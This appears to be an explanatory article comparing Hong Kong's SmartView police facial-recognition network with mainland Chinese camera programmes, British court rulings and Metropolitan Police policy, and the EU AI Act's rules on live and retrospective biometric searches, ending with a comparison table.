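The mainland's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, began building a network of city cameras called Skynet in 2005. About ten years later, a program called Sharp Eyes extended the cameras to small towns and villages and linked cameras belonging to different owners. In 2015, nine government departments set a goal of covering all important public places with cameras by 2020.

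Police in Guiyang, a large city in south-west China, demonstrated their system to the BBC correspondent John Sudworth in December 2017. They added his photograph to a watch list, and officers stopped him seven minutes after he set off through the city. The police knew he was coming, so an ordinary search might take longer. Mainland police had a working real-time alert nine years before Hong Kong's police launched theirs.

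The biggest difference is whom the police look for. Mainland police keep lists of "key persons", which include fugitives and drug users but also people with mental illness and petitioners, who travel to government offices to complain about officials. Some companies that benefited from Sharp Eyes helped the authorities racially profile Uighurs, a largely Muslim minority, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Biometric Update. There is no sign that SmartView is used in either way, though its published rules don't specify who may be on a watch list.

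### Do the mainland's 2025 rules restrict the police?

In March 2025, China's Ministry of Public Security and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued national measures on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June. Anyone who uses the technology must have a specific purpose and a real need for it, and must choose the method that affects people's rights least.

In mainland China, an organisation may install facial recognition equipment in public places only if public security requires it. It must limit the area where it collects faces and put up a prominent sign. The rules ban the equipment in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. An organisation that stores the facial data of 100,000 or more people must register with the provincial regulator.

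On paper, the mainland's rules are stricter than Hong Kong's in some ways. A mainland shopping mall has to tell visitors about facial recognition, while the Hong Kong police have only encouraged malls to put up a SmartView notice. The mainland's 2021 privacy law also treats biometric data as sensitive and gives it extra protection, which Hong Kong's Privacy Ordinance does not.

In practice, the measures mainly affect businesses, such as hotels and housing estates that make people scan their faces to get in. The police can easily argue that their own cameras are necessary for public security. Under the privacy law, state bodies don't have to inform people if doing so would hinder the bodies' work. The ministry that runs the police helped write the measures and helps enforce them, and the courts are under the Communist Party's leadership. A resident therefore has little chance of stopping a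 police search by citing these rules.

None of this law applies in Hong Kong, where a mainland law takes effect only if Beijing adds it to an annex of the Basic Law.

### Is SmartView joined to Sharp Eyes?

Biometric Update says that it is, based only on a similar name, in the article that mentioned the Chung Ying Street pilot.

SmartView's Chinese name, 銳眼, literally means "sharp eyes". The mainland programme usually called "Sharp Eyes" in English has a different Chinese name, 雪亮, or "bright as snow", which comes from an old slogan about how clearly the masses can see.

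The rest of the article describes SmartView. The cameras due to be connected belonged to Hong Kong's railway and government departments. The 292 cases and 512 arrests credited to "Sharp Eyes" by April 2025 are consistent with the Hong Kong police's running totals for SmartView. The article does not mention any cable, contract or agreement for sending pictures to the mainland, and it describes how Sharp Eyes works in Hong Kong as "unclear".

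The two police forces may still share some SmartView data. They cooperate on criminal cases, and Hong Kong's privacy law does little to stop an officer from passing on a picture of a suspect. But there is no published evidence that anyone has joined the two camera networks, which would go much further than sending a picture in one case.

### What have British courts decided?

Britain also has no law specifically about police facial recognition. Officers rely on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and each force's policies.

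Ed Bridges, a resident of Cardiff, brought the first major court case after South Wales Police used live facial recognition near him. He won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The court found that officers had too much freedom to decide who went on the watch list and where to use the cameras. For example, one category on the watch list was "other persons where intelligence is required". The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased.

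The judges did not accept all of Bridges's arguments. They thought that the effect on a passer-by was negligible, and that scanning many other people too did not make it more serious. But they regarded it as "crucial" that the system almost instantly deleted the data of people who did not match. Hong Kong's police could cite this reasoning to defend a brief search, but not to defend storing everyone's faces.

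The second case began in February 2024, when London's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on the watch list. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, went to court, and the Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy during the case.

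In April 2026, the High Court ruled in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) that the Metropolitan Police's new policy on facial recognition was clear enough to be lawful. The claimants did not ask the court whether its use was proportionate. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal is planned.

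The judges also declined to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras or of linking facial recognition to ordinary CCTV, because that "would involve speculation". Hong Kong has built such a system, so although the ruling supports London's use of facial recognition, it is not a precedent for SmartView.

### What do London's rules say?

The Metropolitan Police's published policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: in a place with a lot of crime or where missing people are likely to be, when protecting an important site or a public event under threat, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or vulnerable person will appear.

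Under the policy, the force identifies high-crime areas by dividing London into hexagons 400 metres across and scoring each one for the number, harm and frequency of its crimes. An area qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district.

Before approving an operation, the authorising officer must consider whether it could deter people from attending a lawful protest or place of worship. Hospitals, polling stations and legal advice centres count as especially sensitive. The policy does not ban facial recognition at protests, but the officer must refuse permission if a less intrusive method would work. The Hong Kong police have not published any comparable rule.

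Londoners can normally find out about an operation from the force's website beforehand and from signs at the site, except in urgent cases and some cases involving intelligence. The system immediately deletes the facial template of anyone who doesn't match the watch list and blurs that person's face on the officers' screen. The force deletes the watch list within 24 hours and the video within 31 days, with some exceptions.

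In England and Wales, the authorising officer is usually a superintendent or someone more senior, according to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for police. In Hong Kong, an inspector, who ranks well below a superintendent, can approve a search. But the inspector approves a search for a particular person, while the superintendent approves an operation that may look for thousands of people at once. Hong Kong's rule could therefore be the better check on whether the police need to look for a given individual, if inspectors apply it strictly.

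British watch lists can also be broad. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) allows police to include victims, close associates of wanted people and possible witnesses in exceptional cases. One such witness would be a bystander who was filmed near a knife attack and probably saw the attackers. Greater Manchester's watch list grew from 2,850 people in October 2025 to 9,920 in July 2026.

Those figures come from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), which lists the time, place and results of each operation. Its 56 entries total about 678,000 faces scanned, 263 alerts and 76 arrests. Two of the alerts were false. The register also notes that very bad weather cut short an operation in Eccles, where the cameras scanned 151 faces. The Metropolitan Police reported that its system wrongly flagged ten people in a year, and that officers did not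 stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Hong Kong residents cannot find any of this information about SmartView.

### Is London moving towards a system like Hong Kong's?

From October 2025 to March 2026, London police tested live facial recognition cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon, in the south of the city. The cameras scanned about 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Officers made 173 arrests and will continue to use the cameras there.

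London's Metropolitan Police plans to put cameras in the West End and Soho as well by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, also wants to use more AI to analyse CCTV footage.

But officers still have to be nearby when the Croydon cameras are scanning faces, so that they can speak to anyone the system flags. Those cameras are also dedicated to facial recognition, whereas the Hong Kong police can run face searches on thousands of cameras that various organisations installed for other reasons.

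### How do British police search recordings?

In Britain, "retrospective facial recognition" usually means comparing a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a shop's camera, with a database of known people to find a name. SmartView's retrospective search instead looks through footage for a chosen face.

The British method can identify someone, but a single search doesn't show where that person has been all week, so it would be misleading to cite it as a precedent for following a face from camera to camera. British police also use a third method, in which an officer chooses a person and checks their face, usually by photographing it with a phone. Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology* lists this as "operator-initiated" facial recognition.

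### What new law has Britain promised?

Hong Kong officials cite Britain as an example, but the British government has decided that its own rules are not good enough. On 4 November 2026, twelve days before the Hong Kong launch, it promised a specific law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system".

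Britain's proposed law would allow police to use facial recognition only when its use is proportionate and they believe wanted people could be in the area. Police would have to use software that has passed independent tests for bias. A new watchdog could take forces that broke the rules to court, and a judge could order them to stop using the technology. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect police to use it to find somebody with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

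The British government announced this after a public consultation of about ten weeks. It also considered a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

So far this is only a promise. The bill had not yet come before Parliament on 17 November, when William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, published a statement on the plans. He welcomed the promise but listed seven unanswered questions, including how the law would define necessity and whether the watchdog would have enough money (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). Eight days later, a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition (Home Affairs Committee's *New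 inquiry* (2026)).

Hong Kong's privacy regulator has been much quieter. In October 2025 it declined to say whether the government had consulted it about the plan to expand SmartView, according to NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025).

Britain has been slow to legislate, though. London's police first used live facial recognition in 2016, so they will have used it for more than a decade before Parliament passes a law about it.

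### When may police in the European Union search for a face?

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans police from identifying people in public places in "real time" by their faces or other biometric data, with three exceptions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It also covers searches with a short delay, so that police cannot avoid it by waiting a few minutes.

The exceptions allow police to look for:

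- missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- people who pose an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison.

A court or an independent authority has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start at once, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they have to stop and delete the data and results. They also have to assess the effect on people's rights and report each use to regulators.

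Each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and it may set stricter limits or allow no live searches at all.

Under these rules, police could ask a judge for permission to look for a missing woman with dementia or the armed robber from the Kwun Tong example, but not for a shoplifter. An EU country that had passed the necessary law could therefore allow most of the uses that Hong Kong officials describe in public, though a police inspector could not approve them.

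The EU's AI Act is less strict about searches of recordings than about live facial recognition. Police looking for a particular suspect would need approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours, but not when they first try to identify an unknown suspect. They could not search recordings without a link to a crime or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so police may not have to follow them yet.

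The Act does not cover systems that governments use only for national security, although other European and national laws still apply to them. An EU government could try to avoid the Act's limits by putting a camera system under its security service. SmartView would not qualify for this exemption, because it also serves ordinary policing.

Some campaigners think the exceptions make the ban too weak. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the civil liberties group Statewatch advised Britain not to copy the AI Act and called its safeguards "at best vague". Critics also point to Hungary, where parliament passed a law in March 2025 that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. They argued that this broke the Act, but that depended partly on whether the police system counted as "real time".

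### Do other places really do the same?

The table compares the rules for police searches of public cameras. The British column covers London's live searches, and the EU column covers the AI Act's requirements for live searches.

| | Hong Kong | Mainland China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General police powers and privacy law, with an unpublished guideline | Privacy law and national rules on cameras and facial recognition | General police powers, privacy law and a published policy | AI Act and a national law |
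| Who authorises a search | An inspector or above | The police themselves | Usually a superintendent or above | A court or independent authority |
| Who may be on a watch list | No full list published | No full list published, but police track "key persons" | Published categories, including suspects and missing people | Missing people, certain victims, serious threats and suspects in listed crimes |
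| Is the public told? | Signs near police cameras, but owners decide for connected ones | Signs required, with exceptions for state bodies | Usually online beforehand and by signs | The Act requires no signs, but other laws may |
| Data of people who do not match | Unclear, possibly up to 180 days | No fixed limit for facial data | Template deleted at once, video within 31 days | No fixed period in the Act |
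| Published figures | Cases and arrests for the whole programme | No regular figures | Faces, alerts, false alerts and arrests | Yearly EU reports on live use |

Hong Kong officials can fairly say that police elsewhere also use facial recognition to look for suspects and missing people. Police in Britain, Germany and mainland China do so with live cameras, so the technology alone is not a sign that Hong Kong is becoming like the mainland.

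The argument doesn't justify Hong Kong's rules, because London's police tell people where they are using facial recognition and who may be on a watch list, and EU countries must involve someone outside the police, while Hong Kong does neither. SmartView's design is also closer to the mainland's systems than to London's, because it connects a large, permanent network of cameras from many owners. The police can learn far more about a person's movements from such a network than from a van that stays in one street for an afternoon, which is a reason for stricter rules than London's.

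Hong Kong could copy some of the British safeguards quickly. The police would not need a new law to publish their watch list categories or a register like Greater Manchester's. They could leave out the exact locations of past searches if they worried that publishing them would help offenders.
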